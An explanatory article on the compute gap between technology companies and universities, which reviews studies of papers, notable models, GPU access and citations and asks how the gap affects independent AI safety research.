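# The academic compute divide and independent AI safety research

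## What is the compute divide, and how was it first measured?

The compute divide is unequal access to computing power among groups that research artificial intelligence. Discussions of it usually compare technology companies with universities. "Compute" means the processing power used to train AI models, run them and experiment on them. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) named the divide in *The De-democratization of AI* and made the first systematic attempt to measure it. The divide matters for AI safety because outsiders who want to test a company's model need some of the same chips, and often the company's permission.

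### What compute is for

A model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs on many examples are close to the right ones. Running the model, or inference, means applying the numbers, unchanged, to a new input.

AlexNet is an early example of how much more compute it takes to train a model than to use it once. Two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it in 2012 with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. It was a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) that recognised the contents of photographs. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, training it meant passing 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, which took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Classifying one photograph with the finished network takes about 1.5 billion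 operations, so training took roughly 300 million times as much compute.

According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, a neural network, on two Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) in a bedroom at his parents' house. GPUs are chips for drawing three-dimensional scenes, but they also suit neural networks because training consists largely of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can perform in parallel. AlexNet won the 2012 edition of ImageNet, a yearly image-labelling contest, with a method that most specialists had thought too slow for large problems. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, then took over the field. According to Ahmed and Wahed, researchers everywhere used the same general-purpose processors before 2012 and competed mostly on ideas. Afterwards, a group that could buy more specialised chips had an advantage that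 a better idea might not offset.

Demand for chips then grew much faster than chips got cheaper. OpenAI found that the compute behind headline results had doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. A longer data series from the research group Epoch AI shows slower growth, 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mainly because of higher spending. Compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while a dollar has bought only about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. The largest known AI data centre now has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

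Plenty of good work needed relatively little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used only about sixteen times as much compute as AlexNet, by OpenAI's estimate. Several other influential methods of the decade used less than AlexNet.

Most of a company's research budget goes to work other than the training runs that produce its released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to those final runs. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final runs took 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Running models for users cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Epoch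 AI. An outsider who studies a finished model doesn't need to pay for the final run, but still has to pay for running the model and experimenting on it.

Independent safety research here means research on the risks and control of AI by people not employed by the model's developer. University groups, nonprofit evaluators and government institutes all do some of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024, coordinates measurement work among ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI. Independent researchers can lack different things. A professor may lack chips, while a well-funded institute may have chips but no access to the model it wants to examine. A team that gets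 both from the developer may find it harder to publish bad news about the developer.

### Counting papers against a counterfactual

Ahmed and Wahed studied AI research as a whole, not safety research specifically. They took a list of the most prestigious conferences in computer science, where conferences matter more than journals, and collected the papers from 2000 to 2019. After dropping conferences with too little data, they had 171,394 papers from 57 conferences. Ten were AI conferences, such as NeurIPS in machine learning and CVPR in computer vision, and the other 47 covered fields like cryptography, databases and software engineering. For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as the 46 technology firms on *Fortune*'s list of the world's 500 largest companies or the top 50 universities in the QS world ranking.

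Company authors became more common at AI conferences after 2012, but that might have happened anyway. Measuring the effect of deep learning required a counterfactual, an estimate of how many papers each group would have published there had deep learning not taken off.

The usual tool for this, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. It works only if both would otherwise have moved in parallel, and Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm that theirs would have. They turned to a method from Xu (2017), in *Generalized Synthetic Control Method*, which starts from this equation:

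Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜDᵢₜ + βxᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Y is the number of papers from the group at conference i in year t. D is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 on and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect in question. The term x is the conference's observed traits, in this case its total number of papers, and ε is noise. In the remaining term, which is central to the method, each f is a pattern over time that all the conferences share, such as a slow rise of company research throughout computer science, and λ is how strongly a particular conference follows that pattern. Ahmed and Wahed also give each conference and each year its own constant.

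The estimation has three steps:

1. Using only the 47 non-AI conferences, estimate the shared patterns f and the weight β on conference size.
2. For each AI conference, use the years before 2012 to estimate λ, that is, how closely it had been following each pattern.
3. Carry the patterns forward past 2012 with those λ values. The result is the predicted number of papers without the deep learning boom.

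The effect is the observed count minus the predicted count, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012 to 2019. If the equation predicts 30 company papers at some conference in 2016 and the proceedings contain 80, the effect for that conference and year is 50. The method uses the number of patterns that best predicts the pre-2012 years when each is left out in turn.

### Who gained and who lost

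The table gives the estimates in papers per conference per year, beside each group's average across all 57 conferences. The "Author-weighted" count divides each paper's credit among its authors, whereas the main count gives a full point to every group represented on the paper. The last two columns repeat the main count with other university rankings. Estimates marked "ns" are not statistically significant at conventional levels.

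| Group | Average | Main estimate | Author-weighted | US News 2018 ranking | QS 2011 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44.5 | +22.1 | – | – |
| Universities 1–50 | 67 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +19.0 | +36.9 |
| Universities 51–100 | 35 | +4.2 (ns) | −6.1 | +6.4 | −6.1 (ns) |
| Universities 101–200 | 32 | −0.1 (ns) | −6.2 | −7.1 (ns) | −5.1 (ns) |
| Universities 201–300 | 20 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −14.9 | −13.9 |
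| Universities 301–500 | 22 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −4.2 (ns) | −6.4 |

Large technology firms published about 44 more papers per conference per year than the counterfactual, and the top 50 universities about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. (One passage of the paper has 8 for the 201–300 group, but its regression table and introduction both have 14.) The divide in these data separates the companies and the richest universities from lower-ranked universities.

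Joint papers between firms and universities rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers by firms alone rose by only 8. Of the joint papers, 26 involved a top-50 university and 4 a university ranked 301 to 500. The gains of 44 and 40 therefore overlap heavily, and adding them would count many papers twice. When credit for joint papers is split, both gains fall by half or more, and universities ranked 51st or lower lose ground. The loss in the 201–300 group is the study's most consistent result, appearing under every ranking and both ways of counting.

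"Fewer" here means fewer than predicted for a conference of that size. The prediction uses each conference's actual size, and AI conferences grew fast after 2012. For the 201–300 group, the prediction rises by about 13 papers for every 100 that a conference adds. These universities could therefore have published more AI papers in 2019 than in 2011 and still show a deficit of 14. Ahmed and Wahed write that firms and elite universities "crowded out" the rest. The numbers support this as a loss of share, but do not by themselves establish a fall in output. Ahmed and Wahed also do not address a technical concern about the method. Deep learning itself made the AI conferences grow, so conference size is partly a result of the event whose effect they want to isolate.

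The average also doesn't show how the effect changed over time. For large technology firms, the effect was small until about 2014 and reached around 180 papers per conference in 2019.

For historically Black colleges and universities, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. They had published so little at these conferences before 2012 that their presence could hardly decline, and whatever kept them out was already doing so before GPUs mattered.

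### How far the causal claim reaches

The claim that deep learning's rise caused these shifts holds up fairly well. Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis on two software engineering conferences, treating them as if ImageNet had affected them, and found no effect on company papers. They also ran a placebo test from *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2021), treating the ImageNet shock as if it had come in 2009, and again found no effect (p = 0.34). A different estimator gave similar results.

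Some doubts remain about the size of the effects. Xu warns that the method needs many years of data from before the event, and that it will still produce a counterfactual by extrapolation when the treated and untreated units have little in common. Ahmed and Wahed had at most twelve such years, and about half that for conferences held every second year. They concede that if companies moved their researchers from other fields into AI, company papers in the comparison group would drop and the effect would look too large. They reply that companies had been cutting back on published research in general, which is true of corporate science at large but hardly rules out a shift from one computing conference to another. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because the comparison group includes robotics and information retrieval, which also adopted deep learning.

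The evidence that compute caused this change is much weaker than the evidence that deep learning did. Ahmed and Wahed rely partly on a regression that uses OpenAI's compute figures. A rise of one standard deviation in compute was associated with 29 more company papers per conference per year and 4 more from the top 50 universities, while universities ranked below 100th lost ground. But the compute variable has only one value per year for all organisations, and some values are extrapolated. Anything else that rose steadily in AI after 2012, such as salaries, would fit the regression about as well.

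The rest of the support comes from the words in the papers' abstracts. The study scored them by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which measures how characteristic a term is of a text. The score is term frequency multiplied by inverse document frequency. Term frequency is the number of times the term occurs divided by the number of terms in the text. Inverse document frequency is the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the term. A word scores high if it is frequent in a few abstracts and absent from the others, and zero if it occurs in every abstract, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.

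Ahmed and Wahed compared abstracts from technology firms, top-50 universities and universities ranked 301 to 500 at AAAI, a general AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. Firms scored highest on terms such as "convolutional neural network" and "deep learning". Firms and top-50 universities both scored higher on "GPU" than the lower-ranked universities, whose abstracts put more emphasis on older, less compute-intensive techniques, such as support vector machines, and on how much computation methods required. NeurIPS abstracts showed much the same pattern.

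This could have happened because the lower-ranked universities could not afford the chips, or because they had the chips but no faculty who knew deep learning. The data come from abstracts, which show the methods researchers chose, and include no measure of the hardware that any university or firm owned.

Talent is a serious rival explanation to compute, and much of the evidence for it is in the paper itself. Deep learning was poorly codified in those years, so newcomers learned it mainly by working with people who already knew how. Companies paid such people salaries in the millions, and Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. AlexNet's creators also moved to industry when Google acquired the company they had formed, as Hsu notes.

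Datasets also grew at the same time. ImageNet was both a contest and a collection of labelled photographs orders of magnitude larger than any before it. Hsu describes AlexNet as the first combination of deep networks, big datasets and GPU computing, each of which needed the others. If so, the value of all three jumped in 2012, and firms like Google and Facebook held private data that no university could match. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) likewise treats data, compute and expertise as joint inputs, and attributes power over AI to control of all of them.

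The gains of elite universities are the hardest to explain by compute alone. Ahmed and Wahed write that elite and mid-tier universities both lacked compute and large datasets, yet the elite ones gained 40 papers per conference per year. They explain this as a trade in which firms provided compute and data and elite universities provided scientists with rare expertise. By this account, a university ranked 250th lacked both compute and anything to trade for it.

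Later work has not settled the matter. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors about their resources. Papers that used more compute tended to have more citations, but they found no strong correlation between compute and whether researchers worked in universities or in industry.

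Ahmed and Wahed took their results as the first concrete evidence that governments may have to step in, for instance with a "national research cloud" of shared computers. Such a cloud would let mid-tier universities catch up if a shortage of chips was holding them back, but if they lacked people, much of the benefit would go to the universities that already had them.

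## How large is the gap now, and does it decide whose research counts?

Ahmed and Wahed counted papers, and their data end in 2019. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest measurement of the next few years, but it counts models instead. It starts with a database of about 650 notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, were highly cited or mattered historically, and selects the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period. Academic labs built about 65% of these compute-heavy models in the early 2010s and only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers built about 81% of them in 2022.

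The database also included models that qualified only because many people used them. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded those because companies, unlike universities, already have customers, so that bias doesn't explain the fall to 10%.

The gap was widest for large language models and image generators. Of the 23 such models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model, even though the team had supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Academics kept working on large models, but increasingly on ones that companies had given away. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, 65 papers (about 3% of the total) studied or experimented with Google's 2018 language model BERT or its close relatives, more than three times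 as many as in 2019.

### Hardware, topics and code in conference papers

Most research papers don't present a record-breaking model, so Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at ordinary ones. At NeurIPS 2021, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as teams without them. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, while some had no better hardware than academics did. The comparison uses the hardware's theoretical top speed, so it doesn't show how long anyone ran it. The sample size is also unclear, because a caption gives 2,333 papers but the methods section describes a random sample of 519.

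In a different test, Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of a subfield's papers written by academics alone. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

This is a correlation, and it has an obvious alternative explanation. Companies work on machine translation because they can sell it, and they use their own chips to do so. The list of terms is also loose, since it includes "size", "memory", "days" and "engineering", though Besiroglu and colleagues report that other reasonable word lists give broadly the same result.

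They also asked whether company researchers share less of their code. They drew a sample of NeurIPS papers (565 according to the text, 519 according to a caption), but only 94 of them presented a new model, and the regression uses only those 94. It is a logistic regression, which works with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The coefficient on the fraction of authors from industry is −1.52. Going from no industry authors to all industry authors therefore multiplies the odds of releasing code by e^−1.52, or about 0.22. To turn this into a probability:

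1. Among all-academic teams, 81.4% released their code, so their odds were 0.814 / 0.186 ≈ 4.38.
2. Multiplying by 0.219 gives odds of about 0.96 for an industry-only team.
3. Odds of 0.96 correspond to a probability of 0.96 / 1.96, or about 49%.

Besiroglu and colleagues describe industry-only teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but the drop is 32 percentage points, from 81% to 49%, or 40% in relative terms.

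The regression is decent evidence that company teams share less code, but its estimate of how much less is also very imprecise. With a standard error of 0.719, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.05 to 0.90. If the academic rate is held at 81%, the industry-only rate could be anywhere from 19% to 80%. Authors from industry made up 27% of the average team, so at most 25 of the 94 papers can have come from industry alone.

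### Counting notable models since 2023

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts notable models each year, using data from Epoch AI. Its *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them, or 92%, and universities built one on their own. OpenAI accounted for 19.

The table compares this with the counts first published for the two previous years, from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The last column shows each year's total from the 2026 edition's chart of how developers released their models.

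| Year of release | Edition | Industry | Academia | Industry and academia together | Other | Total in 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | 51 | 15 | 21 | – | 119 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 98 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 95 |

The totals change because Epoch AI compiles the list by hand and keeps adding older models. The 2025 edition had 61 models for 2024, and a year later the total was 98. The well-known count of zero academic models for 2024 therefore came from a list missing more than a third of the entries it had a year later. Stanford HAI warned at the time that the zero meant only that Epoch AI had not yet identified an academic model as notable, and that academic work can take years to gain recognition. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still quoted the zero without this warning.

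Late additions can't explain the whole drop, because the 15 academic models of 2023 also come from a first count. But the criteria have changed too. In the database that Besiroglu and colleagues used, a model could qualify by having 1,000 citations, while Epoch AI now sets that threshold at more than 5,000. A model can also qualify by having over a million monthly users, or by costing more than $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is higher). Few universities could meet either condition, so the list will contain mostly models from organisations with money. Because of these differences in criteria, the 92% for 2025 isn't directly comparable with the 81% for 2022, which covered only the most compute-heavy quarter of models and left out those notable only for their use.

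The rule for assigning models to sectors also matters. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each sector. A company model with one professor among ten authors would not count as a collaboration.

Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were among the top ten by training compute when they came out. A model can be "notable" for other reasons. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, is on the notable list because it was the best at a specialised task. People often confuse the two terms, and Stanford HAI has encouraged this by putting the count of notable models in its 2024 report under the heading "Industry continues to dominate frontier AI research". Academics can still get a model onto the notable list with a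 clever method, but no university has the budget to train one that ranks in the top ten by compute.

Companies also disclose less about the models they build. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. The 2025 edition put the withheld share for 2024 at 61%, but it used the shorter list, so the size of the increase is uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Without that information, even an academic with unlimited chips couldn't reproduce these models.

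### What university researchers have

Allen and Taufer contrast the industry figures with a survey in which a typical academic had about four GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which covered 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Typical respondents could use their four GPUs for days at a time, while those with more access could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest generation of data-centre chips. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, and some complained of waiting days for a free GPU.

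Few respondents could rent chips instead, as 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s (the generation before the H100) at under $200,000, while reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years would cost about $650,000. But the survey was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth, so people unhappy with their access to GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

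Four GPUs can do more than many academics assume. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train several published models from scratch on university hardware, by timing a few training steps and multiplying. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. On four A100 GPUs, it would take 41 days with default settings, but only 18 with the best combination of standard efficiency techniques. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would still take 170 days on the same four GPUs. Most survey respondents used their GPUs to run existing models, adapt them or train small ones. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch in the usual sense, and all of those models had under a billion parameters.

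Access to compute also varies greatly among academics. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had only four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer. Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), the cluster has 1,144 Nvidia GPUs, 808 of them H100s or the newer H200s. The university is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size.

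Even on Harvard's Kempner cluster, one user can use only 16 GPUs at once, and an account, which several people may share, can use only 96. The largest known AI data centre has more than a thousand times the capacity of the whole cluster.

GPUs were already highly concentrated in an earlier survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62% of participants had fewer than eight GPUs, while fifteen people, about 7% of the sample, had 86% of all the GPUs reported. The sample included company researchers, so the gap isn't purely between universities.

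An older survey of more than 400 AI researchers, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found instead that academics and company researchers used similar amounts of hardware. More of them named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they took on. This conflicts less with the evidence of a gap than it seems to, because CSET surveyed AI researchers generally, and many of their projects need little compute. Those who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough. A shortage of chips is a serious problem for people who train or run large models, but a minor one for much of the rest of the field.

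### Does more compute bring more citations?

Universities still produce most AI papers, including most of the influential ones. They accounted for 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11% for companies, according to Stanford HAI. Of each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, partly because company labs publish less than they used to. More compute could still help one paper get cited over another, even though having the most compute doesn't guarantee the most citations.

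Two recent studies tested this and seem to disagree. Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They picked out 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt, and used a language model to extract the number and type of GPUs from each. The median number of GPUs was four, the same as in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey.

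Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more strongly with total processing speed, which also reflects the quality of the chips. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of compute from that of a famous lab or a fashionable topic. They also conclude that more compute makes acceptance at top conferences more likely, but their evidence is weak. It comes from one conference, ICLR, where rejected papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, though the two distributions were very similar.

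Missing data are a serious problem for this study. Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. When Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, 46% of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more GPUs than that, often for experiments left out of the paper.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from the three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's GPU capability as

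capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU,

using the largest set-up that the paper described. Eight A100s, at about 310 trillion operations per second each, come to roughly 2,500 trillion. The median in 2025 was 1,248 trillion, or about four A100s. Only 5,360 papers gave enough detail for this calculation.

In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of these papers by capability had 84–90% of the reported capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Chen and colleagues ran a regression on 2,194 papers from those years, comparing each with papers on the same topic from the same year and adjusting for conference and team size. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Including capability raised R², the share of the variation in rankings that the regression explains, by 0.0042. With a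 different adjustment of citations for field, the effect was 1.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both studies found a positive association, and much of the apparent conflict comes from how they measured citations. Hao and colleagues used raw counts. When Chen and colleagues did the same, keeping their other adjustments, ten times the capability went with 61% more expected citations. This is compatible with the 3.5-percentile-point result because most papers get a handful of citations and a few get hundreds, so a slightly better chance of writing a highly cited paper raises the average a lot but barely moves the typical paper. In Chen and colleagues' data, 14.5% of the papers with high capability were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others.

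The 3.5 points may well be too low. Capability is a crude stand-in for compute used, because the same eight GPUs could have run for an hour or for three months, and such random error usually pulls an estimate towards zero. Comparing papers only within their own topic also leaves out one of the main ways compute could matter. A group with many GPUs can work on a high-capability topic such as language-model agents, while a group with two may have to stay with syntax or sentiment analysis. If compute-heavy topics attract more attention, a ranking within topics doesn't capture that advantage. Besiroglu and colleagues' figures on subfields suggest that this sorting happens. But some of the association probably arises because better-known teams also have better hardware. Adding the authors' and institutions' records to the regression lowered the estimate from 3.1 points to 2.7 in the papers with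 full data.

Compute strongly influences who can build the largest models, but it has much less influence on whose papers other researchers cite. Neither citation study can measure research that was never done, and in the 2023 survey of NLP researchers, 57% said a lack of computing resources had left them unable to run experiments.

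## Does the gap push academics out of safety research?

The compute divide keeps academics out of some safety research, mainly experiments that involve training the largest models, but it hasn't kept them out of the field. University groups publish many safety papers. A lack of access to companies' models and data often holds them back, and extra chips would not fix that.

### The argument about scrutiny

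Besiroglu and colleagues argue that if academics drop out of compute-heavy research, companies' models will get less scrutiny, meaning less testing, checking and criticism. Their argument has five steps:

1. Companies build nearly all of the largest models.
2. They release less about their models than academics would, to protect trade secrets and to avoid blame for misuse.
3. Their incentives to look for flaws, and to publish them, are weak.
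4. Academics work at arm's length from the companies, and their careers reward publication.
5. Therefore, fewer academics in compute-heavy research means less scrutiny of the models that matter most.

The model counts and disclosure figures for 2025 support the first two steps, although some companies do release open-weight models.

The third step is plausible but only partly right. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that buyers and regulators poorly understand AI's risks, that harms such as reduced trust online fall mostly on other people, and that being first to market may be more profitable than testing carefully. They also concede that companies profit from finding some flaws, because a more reliable model is worth more. Companies are therefore likely to study failures that annoy their customers but neglect those that mainly harm other people.

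A company that finds flaws in its models may not publish them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes a large policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there told the publication that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and concern one company, and companies sometimes publish unflattering results. For example, Anthropic staff helped write a study, described below, in which Anthropic's models were worse than people at judging research proposals.

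For the fourth step, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and co-authors, some of whom worked at Google. Google reportedly dismissed one of them over the critique. The case is good evidence that independence matters, but it also weakens the fifth step, because writing the critique didn't require training a large model. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't measure how much testing or criticism any model received, so the loss of scrutiny is a prediction.

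### Who writes the safety papers?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). It covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and uses keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and security.

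Two of the paper's tables have a row for "all generative AI" that leaves out the safety papers. The figures below include them and match the paper's other totals. The "author-weighted" counts again split each paper's credit among its authors.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, any author | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers, any author | 6,899 | 2,540 |
| Safety papers, author-weighted | 438 | 255 |
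| All generative AI papers, author-weighted | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety share of papers, author-weighted | 12% | 17% |
| Citations per paper, all generative AI | 22 | 78 |

The universities wrote more safety papers by either method, while the companies devoted a larger share of their output to safety. Strauss and colleagues' claim that corporations carry out the "vast preponderance" of AI research conflicts with their own table, in which the six universities published more than twice as much as the five companies. The table also leaves out every other university.

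Companies are well ahead on citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. But a single paper can change a company's citation total a lot. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data omitted an OpenAI paper, with about 13,000 citations, on training models with human feedback. Including it would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research from 17,709 to about 30,700.

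Companies and universities also study different things. Company research focuses on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities do most of the influential work on ethics and bias. A keyword search, with papers weighted by author, found 53 university papers on misinformation and 53 on medical settings, compared with eight and nine from companies. On hallucinations and other errors of accuracy, universities had 28 papers and companies had 24. This fits the idea that companies study the flaws their customers notice, though the numbers are small and the keywords crude.

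More GPUs would do little to fill these gaps. To find out whether a chatbot misleads patients or encourages dependence, a researcher needs records of how people use it. Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies have complete records.

Safety research has also grown quickly at the main machine learning conferences. A language model was used to classify papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by their titles and abstracts. It labelled nine as AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, although the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the specialist safety community, and much of it probably came from ordinary university departments.

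The ranking of organisations at these conferences depends on who gets the credit. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, Google DeepMind leads with 107 safety papers, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. If it counts only for the organisation that led the work, MATS (a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors) comes first with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Other organisations therefore led about 65 of the papers with a Google DeepMind author. The second method favours Mila, because its count includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or mentored.

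Collaboration with company staff gives outsiders a way into research on company models, but the resulting papers aren't independent. A network study by social science PhD students, *What holds AI safety together?*, maps these ties in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It measures each institution's position by eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions that write papers with other well-connected institutions:

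cᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

Here c is an institution's centrality, λ is a constant and w is the strength of the tie between two institutions. A joint paper with n authors from one institution and m from the other has a strength of ln(1 + nm), so five authors from each give a stronger tie (3.3) than nine from one and one from the other (2.3).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers per institution, but elite universities had the highest centrality. The students conclude that the companies are insular. But their sample is a hand-picked canon, and one commenter pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows in such programmes may also list their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

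Paper and citation counts don't measure influence on the models people use. A company's safety team can change how its next model behaves without publishing anything, and a widely cited university paper may not affect any product.

### What academics say

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, and that some regard research without access to them as less relevant. According to the same article, access also varies within companies. Some employees report having little more access than academics do, so a job at a company may provide less than an applicant expects.

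Adam Gleave, founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that academic computer science isn't structured to support frontier training, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and a team of expensive engineers. Few people dispute this, but most safety research doesn't involve building a frontier model.

Student interest in safety research is strong. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia "is not hurting for students". Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years.

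Compute is only one of several reasons to leave a university. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in frontier research. And until recently, according to Krueger, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Much of the field developed outside universities because of this lack of interest, which a shortage of GPUs can't explain.

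Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, say that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This would save a lot of money on chips, but universities would still need access to companies' proprietary models, which Chesterman and Loy say universities find increasingly hard to examine or reproduce.

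### What different kinds of safety work need

Safety research ranges from mathematics that needs only a whiteboard to experiments that only a few companies could run. The table sorts five common kinds by what they require. An API (application programming interface) lets outsiders send inputs to a company's model and receive its outputs.

| Kind of work | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Little or none | None |
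| Writing benchmarks | Little, but much expert time | Any model to try them on |
| Interpretability of small models | One or a few GPUs | Downloadable weights |
| Tests through an API | Usage fees, no chips of one's own | The developer's permission; outputs only |
| Training experiments at frontier scale | Up to 100,000 GPUs or more | Unreleased models and training methods |

A university group with four GPUs can do the first four. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can be done well on small open models and is the largest topic in the conference data, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers since 2019. Only 55 papers cover tests for dangerous capabilities, and nine cover AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. These topics are newer, and much of the work on them appears in preprints and blog posts that the count leaves out, so the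 low numbers don't prove that academics can't do this work.

The main scientific risk is that results from small models won't hold for large ones. A professor can show that a method makes a two-billion-parameter model more honest, but may be unable to check whether it works on a frontier model.

### Does automation make compute matter more?

AI agents can now do some alignment research. If they supply the labour, the group with the most chips might get the most research done, but the experiments published so far have been cheap.

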